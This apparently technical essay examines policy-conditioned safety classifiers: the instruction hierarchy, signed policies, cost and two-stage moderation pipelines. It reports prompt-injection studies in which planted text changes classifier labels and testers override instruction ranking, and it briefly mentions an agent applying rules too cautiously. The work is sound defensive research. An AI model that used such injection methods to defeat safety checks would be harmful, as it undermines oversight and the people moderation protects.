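*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that language models in general are useful because they respond to unfamiliar instructions and arguments, and that restricting what can influence them also restricts what they can help with. A classifier, though, could in principle be trained to follow the policy P closely and ignore any instructions in the item x.

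Training the classifier cannot solve the problem of an altered policy. If an intruder deletes a rule, the resulting text may be identical to what the owner would have produced by deleting the same rule. The classifier cannot determine from the policy text whether an edit was authorized, so something else has to check.

### Ranking instructions by source

Language models receive text in messages, and the software that assembles the input assigns each message a role. Writing "system message" in a post does not change the role of the message that contains the post. The role is useful only if the model has learned to take it into account.

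The instruction hierarchy, an idea from 2024, is a rule for doing so. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, where a tool message holds text from outside sources such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions of source i, with the most trusted source first. Then

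Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the provider permits only the answers "VIOLATION" and "SAFE", and the forum's policy requires "VIOLATION" for a cheating tip. If a post containing such a tip asks for "SAFE", the classifier ignores the request because the policy has already ruled out that answer.

But if the policy does not settle the case, either answer is still possible, and the rule would let instructions in the post determine which one the classifier gives. The rule is sensible for a chatbot, which should do what its user wants within the limits set by others. A classifier should never follow instructions in the item it is classifying, so the operator has to write this stricter rule into the policy, as Park and colleagues did for PolicyGuard, and decide what happens in case of doubt.

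Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between sources. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict, and a short program graded each answer so that errors by a grading model couldn't affect the training. Another model continually searched for conflicts that the current version handled badly. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training also included tasks that only looked as if they required a refusal. Without these tasks, the model became slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

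The same training made the model follow a supplied safety policy more faithfully. With such a policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% without a loss of helpfulness. This supports the idea that a model can learn both to obey the policy and to resist instructions in the item. The training also gives whoever controls the system message more power over the model.

Paid testers who could refine their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check, in which the same model judged whether the answer respected the hierarchy, lowered this to 7.1%. That check is a policy-conditioned classifier, with the hierarchy as its policy.

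When system and developer messages conflicted, the model followed the system message 86% of the time both before and after training, while its scores for conflicts with users rose to 95%. In a hosted classifier, the provider writes the system message and the operator writes the developer message, so any base rules the provider puts in the same prompt depend on the model following the system message.

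*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, whose overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, they ranked the system above the user in 84.6% of conflicts, but the user above a tool in only 69.6%. The lower figure matters for classifiers that judge agents' records, because those records contain a lot of text from tools.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on the hierarchy too, so that providers and developers could each control rules at their own level. In OpenAI's technical report, the model's results are mostly worse than those of the general models it started from. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model respected the higher-ranked message.

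| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system message secret | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Resist a user's attempt to take control | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Withhold a phrase the system message bans | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Withhold a phrase the developer bans | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |

With two further tests about passwords included, the safeguard models scored lower in 10 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI does not know why. Training a model to apply whatever policy it receives may also have made it more willing to accept instructions from sources it should not obey. But these were chat tests, and OpenAI advises against using the models for chat. The tests did not measure how often an item overrides the policy during classification.

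There may also be more sources of text than a fixed set of roles can cover. The forum has a provider, its own staff, clubs and posts, and an agent's record adds tools and files. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each piece of text a numerical rank. But current models' behavior changes with the exact numbers even when the order stays the same, so ranks of 82 and 61 may not work like ranks of 3 and 2.

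### Where the rules stand in the prompt

The clearest measurement on a classifier comes from sorting news articles by topic rather than from a safety task. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted text in the articles to change the models' answers and compared several defences. The figures are for gpt-6-luna and the more effective of two planted texts.

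| Defence | Articles whose label changed as the planted text demanded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One-sentence warning after the question | 99% |
| Markers around the article and explicit rules, after the question | 33% |
| Same markers and rules, with the rules in a system message | 3% |

The rules had the same wording in the last two rows, so their position alone accounts for the drop from 33% to 3%. With the rules in the system message, the rate fell from 100% to 2% on two other language models. Text written to defeat this defence still changed 89% of gpt-6-luna's labels when the rules followed the question, but only 4% when they were in the system message. On one specialised model, the brief warning alone prevented every change. The defences barely affected accuracy on ordinary articles. Yao and colleagues compared positions on only one model, and a safety policy is much longer than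 a question about topics, so other operators should expect different numbers.

Restricting a classifier's output to "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" stops it from passing a planted message to the next program, but it can still wrongly answer "SAFE". Confidence scores are also only a partial defence. Low confidence separated labels changed by planted text from normal ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But with the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, a low-confidence alarm missed 36% to 73% of the labels that the weaker planted text had changed on the three language models.

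PolicyGuard combines several of these measures. Its policy is in the system message and instructs the model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, to treat the programmer's prompt only as content. The model must answer in a fixed format with "allow", "block" or "review", and the system is designed to block after any error or timeout. On 927 test prompts, which included attempts to manipulate the classifier, it stopped 96.5% of the forbidden ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Of its 13 misses, 2 were disguised attempts at manipulation. Park and colleagues did not test the finished system against attackers who knew its policy. About 10% of answers in the test broke the format, and the researchers recovered a verdict from them instead of blocking, so the figures do not describe the system as designed.

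### Signed and versioned policies

To check where a policy came from, its owner can sign it. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if a single character does, and the owner encodes it with a private key:

σ = Sign(H(text, version, parent), K).

Here H is the hash, K the owner's key, and "parent" identifies the policy from which this one derives. Before each use, a program outside the model checks σ against the text and rejects the policy if they don't match. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies this method to the prompts of AI agents. It also links records in a chain, where each hash includes the one before it, so nobody can remove a record undetected.

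*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested such checks on records in an agent's memory. The checks rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model read them. This confirms that the software worked as designed, but does not estimate how well it would resist a determined attacker. In a separate test, a source with valid authorisation still caused harmful deletions within its permitted area in 31 of 42 trials. The equivalent for a classifier is a signed policy containing a bad rule.

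PolicyGuard recorded a hash of its final policy so that nobody could change it unnoticed between the last edit and the test. An operator could check the policy's hash every time the classifier starts. A version history helps with repair by showing when a bad rule took effect, and therefore which verdicts to review. Noor and Jiang's results suggest that normal use won't fix a bad rule on its own. The over-broad rule stayed in memory during later normal use, and success on the affected tasks recovered only to about 60–65%.

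*Prompt Governance?* (2026) warns against letting people govern a prompt just because they can easily edit it. If any developer at the forum can edit the policy file, whoever is fixing a bug that day can end up deciding what members may say. Requiring a named policy owner to sign off on changes prevents this but makes them slower.

### Testing every edit

Besides requiring a signature to prove who approved an edit, the operator can test what the edit does by running the classifier on a fixed set of items with known verdicts after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, stored and versioned with the prompt, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a new model version should trigger the same tests. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), the measured violation rate rose from 0.00 to 0.12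 after an edit removed a reminder about policy, and the developers reversed the edit.

Small test sets miss rare effects. If an edit wrongly changes 1% of verdicts, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes none of the errors is 0.99ⁿ, which is 61% for 50 cases and 13% for 200. Testers should therefore choose cases deliberately, with at least one on each side of every rule and exception. The cases also need the same protection as the policy, or an intruder could change both.

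Noor and Jiang measured the benefit of testing rules before they take effect. For each new rule, a model wrote eight legitimate requests that the rule might wrongly block. The system also checked whether the rule mentioned who had made the request. It narrowed rules that failed and tested them again. Success on legitimate tasks rose from 52% to 88% with one agent and from 44% to 60% with another, while the original attack still failed every time. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 needed no change, 9 became narrower and 1 stayed too broad. Some failures remained because the agent applied correctly worded rules too cautiously.

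### Rules that no operator can remove

Tests and signatures leave the authorised but harmful policy untouched. A provider can limit it with a minimum set of rules that applies to every customer. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe a policy language in which each lower level can only add restrictions. If a policy consists of allowed resources R and denied resources D, a company's policy and a team's policy combine as

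R = R₁ ∩ R₂ and D = D₁ ∪ D₂.

An action needs permission from both levels, so no later policy can restore what the base policy denies. The proof covers lists of named resources, such as databases and files, and assumes that the policy store is secure. Prose rules can't be intersected this exactly, but a provider can get a similar guarantee for a classifier by judging each item twice, once under the base policy P₀ and once under the operator's policy P, and flagging it if either verdict is "violation". The first check doesn't include the operator's text, so that text cannot weaken it.

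Putting both policies in one prompt takes less computation, but it relies on the model to rank them, and 86% for conflicts between system and developer is a weak guarantee. Some base rules can be enforced without a model. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026), a study of agents that control physical devices, six language models checked requests to open a lock against a written policy with seven conditions. Two of them let through more than 40% of unauthorised requests, and another rejected 40% of legitimate ones. A rule in ordinary code gave the same answer whichever model ran the agent. But code can only enforce conditions that a program can look up, such as a user's role or the time of day, and most rules about content require judgment.

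The provider's base policy also has to be narrow, because operators may add bans but never lift them. If it banned all talk of sexual organs, the medical site could not restore its exception for anatomy. The base policy should cover material that practically no legitimate customer permits, such as child sexual abuse images, and leave the two sites' disagreements to their own policies. It needs stricter control than any single operator's file because a mistake in it affects every customer at once.

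Even a perfect minimum only prevents operators from permitting too much. The forum owner who bans criticism of the owner is adding a restriction, so the combined system will enforce it. Preventing this would require a separate list of content that no operator may ban, such as a member's report of a threat. A provider could enforce that list by sending such posts to a person outside the forum's staff instead of acting on them automatically.

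## Speed, cost and using both kinds together

A policy-conditioned classifier needs more computation than a fixed-policy one because it has to process the policy text with every item and often writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Judging each item twice, first under a base policy and then under the operator's, roughly doubles that computation.

### What the policy and the reasoning cost

Suppose an average post on the gaming forum has 40 tokens and the forum's policy has 2,000. A fixed-policy classifier processes 40 tokens per post and a policy-conditioned one processes 2,040, or 51 times as many. At a million posts a day, the policy-conditioned classifier processes 2.04 billion tokens. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists prices per million tokens of $0.03 for gpt-oss-120b, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices,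 the forum would pay about $61, $5,100 or $10,200 a day for input tokens alone.

Reasoning mainly adds time. A language model processes its whole input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. *LPG* reports timings for several classifiers run on one graphics processor (GPU), one item at a time.

| Model | Reasoning before the verdict | Average seconds per item |
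|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | None | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.24 |
| LPG-4B | 10 internal states | 0.75 |
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 1.30 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written out | 4.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | Written out | 8.38 |

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B about 35 times slower. The times are only a rough guide, because a busy server handles many items at once. DynaGuard-8B also took more than five times as long as the version half its size, and size alone can hardly explain that gap.

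*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) compares classifiers that enforce Airbnb's policy on transparent pricing and payment in a working service. Airbnb checks content before it appears on the site, so the classifier has to return a score within 200 milliseconds. The engineers trained a small open model, Gemma 4 E2B, on hundreds of thousands of examples, which raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, given a 400-word prompt, took about 900 milliseconds. At thousands of requests a minute, they cost roughly 100 times as much as the one GPU that ran the small classifier.

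A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples raised the large proprietary models' F1 by one to three points, to roughly the small classifier's level. The prompt was much less helpful to the models that were fast enough for Airbnb. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to the proprietary models.

The comparison slightly favours the small classifier. The engineers chose the threshold that gave it the best F1 on the test data, but most of the proprietary models return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. The costs also cover only serving, not labelling the training examples. Even so, at Airbnb's volume, a hundredfold difference in serving cost would pay for a lot of labelling.

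Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, however, the proprietary models were cheaper, because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Thirty requests a minute is about 43,000 a day, more than many forums receive. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for low-volume tasks and for tasks that change from week to week.

### Processing the policy once

In most language models, the calculations for a token depend only on the tokens before it. If the policy comes first and stays the same, a server can store the calculations for it and reuse them for every item. If the item comes first, the server has to process the policy again for every item. Putting the rules in a system message before the item therefore saves computation, and it also helped one model resist planted text.

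Airbnb's longer prompt raised the cost of the frontier models by only 20% to 40%, partly because their vendors charge less for stored input. Airbnb's engineers assumed that 71% of the input qualified for this discount, a higher share than they saw in practice. Jev's vendor offers no such discount, and Jev's cost quadrupled.

Another method is to leave most of the policy out of the prompt. Hugging Face's *RePolicy 4B* describes a guard model for agents that is given only the titles of the policies. The model requests the full text of those that seem relevant, then judges the agent's record. This shortens the input but takes two steps, and according to Featherless' *RePolicy 4B*, a page from a hosting company, it costs more than a guard model that answers in one pass. The model may also fail to retrieve an exception that is filed under an unexpected title.

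### Compressing the reasoning or skipping it

LPG-4B keeps a reasoning step but doesn't put it into words. An ordinary model chooses a token at each step and takes that token as its next input. LPG-4B instead feeds its own final-layer activations back in:

e_next = Proj(h).

Here h is the list of numbers the last layer has computed, and Proj is a learned conversion into the form the model accepts as input. The model does this ten times, four to infer what the user intends and six to compare the conversation with the policies. It then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

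Without further constraints, these ten states could encode anything. The researchers therefore trained a teacher model to write out its reasoning in full, then trained LPG-4B to match the teacher's activations at the end of each stage and at the start of the verdict. They also required LPG-4B to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning from the states. Matching the activations at the start of the verdict mattered most, and accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points without it.

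LPG-4B runs about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, but Qwen3-4B is a general model that nobody trained to keep its reasoning short. The advantage is smaller in a fairer comparison between versions trained on the same data with different amounts of reasoning. On the altered DynaBench, accuracy was 68.1% without reasoning, 72.2% with ten states, and about 73.1% with written reasoning. Ten states took 0.87 seconds per item, and written reasoning took almost five times as long. Compressing the reasoning into ten states thus preserves most of the five-point gain, but it removes the text a developer could read to see how the model interpreted a rule. It also did not prevent the rule blindness that LPG-4B showed in the crossed test.

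*SingGuard* describes a model that can reason or not, as the operator chooses. In fast mode it gives a verdict and the name of the broken rule. In slow mode it goes through the active rules one by one before answering. In hybrid mode it first computes a provisional verdict y₀ and its confidence in it:

s = p(y₀) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)).

If s reaches the operator's threshold τ, the model stops there. Otherwise it goes on to reason. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.15, with the rest spread over irrelevant words. Then s is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80, so if τ is 0.90 the model goes on to reason. If the fast answer takes 0.2 seconds, the reasoning takes 4 seconds, and one item in five needs reasoning, the average time per item is 1 second.

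Hybrid mode works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. This may not hold when an operator has just reversed a familiar rule, because the model may confidently return the conventional verdict and stop before checking the new text. Ant Group's researchers recommend slow reasoning when the supplied policy changes the usual label. An operator could use slow mode for every item that a recent edit might affect, then return to hybrid mode once tests show that the fast verdicts follow the edit. On the SingGuard team's own test of changed rules, reasoning added only about 2 points of accuracy, so the loss from skipping it may be small on average.

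### Scores for a supplied policy in one pass

Several models released in 2026 take a written policy but return only scores. Their makers often call them decision models. Because they write no text, they avoid the slow part of a language model's work and can run on simpler software. *Prelude* (Pan, Nie and colleagues) describes a serving system that drops the bookkeeping needed for long answers when a request returns at most one token.

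Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters for text and images, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. An instruction before the question can set the context and strictness and define what counts as unsafe. The model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no", here a and b, become a score between 0 and 1:

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, claims that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size. For training, the developers wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a similar one.

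PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, scores an item for several categories at once. Musubi intends it for live chat, where a check that takes seconds is too slow. According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, an earlier version supported both designs, since it could score items against a fixed taxonomy or against categories and short rules that the operator typed in.

Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that when one prompt asks several questions, the verdict on one policy can sway the verdict on the next. Separate calls prevent this but multiply the cost. Zentropi says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent and built its server to process a long policy once. It still suggests repeating low-confidence decisions one at a time before a sensitive action, so the answers are probably not fully independent. At CoPE-B-S1's regular price of $0.01 per million tokens, classifying the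 forum's million posts would cost about $20 a day.

On Zentropi's own benchmark of how closely models follow a supplied policy, CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766, compared with 0.777 for GPT-5.4, 0.724 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4's low score fits the results of other tests of fixed taxonomies. The order of the other models is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.516, far below gpt-oss-120b, while on SafePyramid its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, did much better than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

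The evidence of rule blindness is also strongest for verdicts given in a single pass, but the crossed test about bank accounts did not include Shieldstral, PolicyLM or CoPE-B-S1. Until somebody runs that test on them, an operator should not assume that a high score on a maker's benchmark means the model applies exceptions correctly.

### Sending only some items to the slower model

An operator can also use both designs, with a fast classifier screening everything and a slower policy-conditioned one judging what the first flags. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to find content on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then applies a detailed taxonomy to decide how the system should respond. For images and Sora 2 videos, Safety Reasoner checks the output at several steps and can block it during generation.

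Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the user is already reading the reply, and if it finds a problem, OpenAI intervenes afterwards. This suits harms that take many messages to cause. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that someone seeking help with a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored advice, so a single reply that gets past one safeguard is less of a concern. The argument does not apply to an agent that deletes files, because the harm is done before Safety Reasoner finishes.

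GPT-5.6 also has a first stage that uses less compute. For two of the three models in the family, classifiers monitor the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. When the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a separate check is complete. OpenAI kept these system-level safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and improved how they handle context from other conversations.

OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation, which adds 19% to the computation used for everything else. Anthropic's 2025 fixed-policy system added 23.7% to its chatbot's computation, so fixed-policy classifiers don't necessarily use less computation, though the two companies may have counted different things.

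*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at DoorDash, the delivery company. DoorDash previously had a language model judge every message, which was costly. Fast internal models now filter out the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the forum receives one million posts, of which 10,000 violate its policy. The first stage has a recall of 95% and passes 3% of all posts to the second stage, which has a recall of 90% on the violations it receives.

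| | Violations | Permitted posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Stopped at the first stage | 500 | 969,500 |
| Passed to the second stage | 9,500 | 20,500 |
| Violations caught by the second stage | 8,550 | – |

Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Of the 1,450 missed violations, 500 never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second classifier could not raise overall recall above 95%.

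If a second-stage check costs as much as 100 first-stage checks, and each first-stage check costs one unit, the two stages cost 1,000,000 + 30,000 × 100, or 4 million units. Sending every post to the slower classifier would cost 100 million. If that classifier also caught 90% of violations when it saw every post, the forum would give up 4.5 points of recall to save 96% of the cost. It can recover some of that recall by lowering the first threshold and paying for more second-stage checks.

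The calculation changes when the forum adds a rule against plot spoilers. The staff put the rule in the second stage's policy, but the first stage was trained on examples of insults and cheating, so it treats spoilers like any other harmless post. It sends about 2% of harmless posts (20,500 of 990,000) to the second stage. If 1,000 of the million posts contain spoilers, about 21 reach the second stage, and even a perfect second stage could catch only those. It catches 19, so overall recall for the new rule is 1.9%, although a test of the second stage alone would show 90%.

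OpenAI's first stage partly avoids this because it selects content by subject. If a rule about biology changes, the first stage can stay as it is because the subject is still biology. A rule on a new subject still needs a new selector.

The forum could use one of the single-pass models as its first stage and give it the same policy text. Rule blindness would do less harm there, because LPG-4B usually found the rule that covered a case and then misapplied it, and a first stage only needs to flag cases where some rule might apply. A slower reasoning model can then handle the exceptions. This design is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether it works better than a trained first stage.

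Whatever the first stage is, the forum should send the second stage a random sample of the posts the first doesn't pass on. A 1% sample would be about 9,700 posts and contain around ten of the missed spoilers, enough to show that the first stage is missing them. It would add about a third to the second stage's workload.

The nonprofit ROOST and Musubi released a guide to these choices in October 2026. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) summarises the guide's advice to compare models by accuracy on one's own policy, cost at one's own scale, speed and ease of steering. The guide also covers when to pass items from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is better. Musubi makes PolicyLM, and the two organisations published the guide to mark its release, so the guide's examples of where PolicyLM fits are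 partly a vendor's recommendations.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Once a policy stops changing, an operator can use a policy-conditioned model to label training data for a fixed-policy classifier, much as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3Guard. The model can be slow because the labeling happens offline. According to Ponak in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral AI built Shieldstral partly for similar work, screening the datasets that the company uses to fine-tune its models.

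Labelling 300,000 of the forum's posts under the 2,000-token policy means processing 612 million tokens. At GPT-5.4's price this costs about $1,530, less than a third of the cost of running the same model on one day's million posts. The forum also pays for reasoning, human checks and the training itself, but only once. Airbnb's result suggests how good a small classifier can become with that many examples, provided the labels are right.

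Models can produce fairly reliable labels. To label part of SingGuard's training data, Ant Group's researchers gave several large open models a written guideline and kept only the items on which the models agreed. On a set that people had labelled, the procedure was more than 90% accurate at separating safe from unsafe. Scattered mistakes do limited damage, because training on many examples partly averages them out. A consistent misreading is worse, because the new classifier will learn it and the operator can no longer fix it by editing a sentence of the policy. People should therefore check labels on both sides of each exception before training.

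An operator with a two-stage system already has second-stage verdicts to train on, but only for posts that the first stage passed on. A classifier trained on these alone would have no examples of the violations that the first stage missed, so the forum needs to add randomly chosen posts. It should also keep all the posts after training so that, if the policy changes, the policy-conditioned model can relabel them under the new text.

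Ant Group's researchers also found a way to cut the cost while still giving the classifier its policy as input. Their 2-billion-parameter SingGuard was much worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at handling new rules and exceptions. They had the small model write its own answers, calculated the probabilities the large model would have given to every possible next token at each point, and trained the small model to bring its probabilities closer to these. The researchers report that this improved the small model's ability to follow changed policies.

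### Resetting the threshold

An edit to the policy can make an old threshold useless. Suppose violations scored about 0.9 and permitted posts about 0.3 under the forum's old rule on insults, and the staff set the threshold at 0.6. They then add several exceptions, and the same classifier now scores violations at about 0.55 and permitted posts at about 0.1. It still ranks every violation above every permitted post, so its AUROC is still 1, but it no longer flags anything.

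Some makers describe their models' scores as calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of items scored 0.8 should be violations. Scores that are calibrated across a maker's test data may not be calibrated for a particular policy or site. Zentropi says that no calibration suits every platform, because each has a different mix of content.

To choose a new threshold, the staff have to label some posts under the new policy. A small random sample contains too few violations to measure recall precisely. If 2.7% of posts are violations, as on Bluesky, 1,000 random posts contain about 27, and a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The staff can get a better estimate with the same effort by labelling extra posts with scores near the old threshold and weighting the results by how common each score is. They can also run the new policy on old posts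 before it takes effect. DoorDash's moderation platform, for example, lets staff test a new workflow on past messages.

A model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. On Airbnb's task, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, but the company would have preferred fewer false alarms, even with more misses. The engineers would have had to rewrite the prompt to change that balance.

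In a two-stage system, editing the second stage's policy may also require changing the first stage's threshold. If the forum starts to ban mild insults as well as severe ones, many of the newly banned posts will score too low to reach the second stage. The staff then have to lower the threshold and pay for more second-stage checks.
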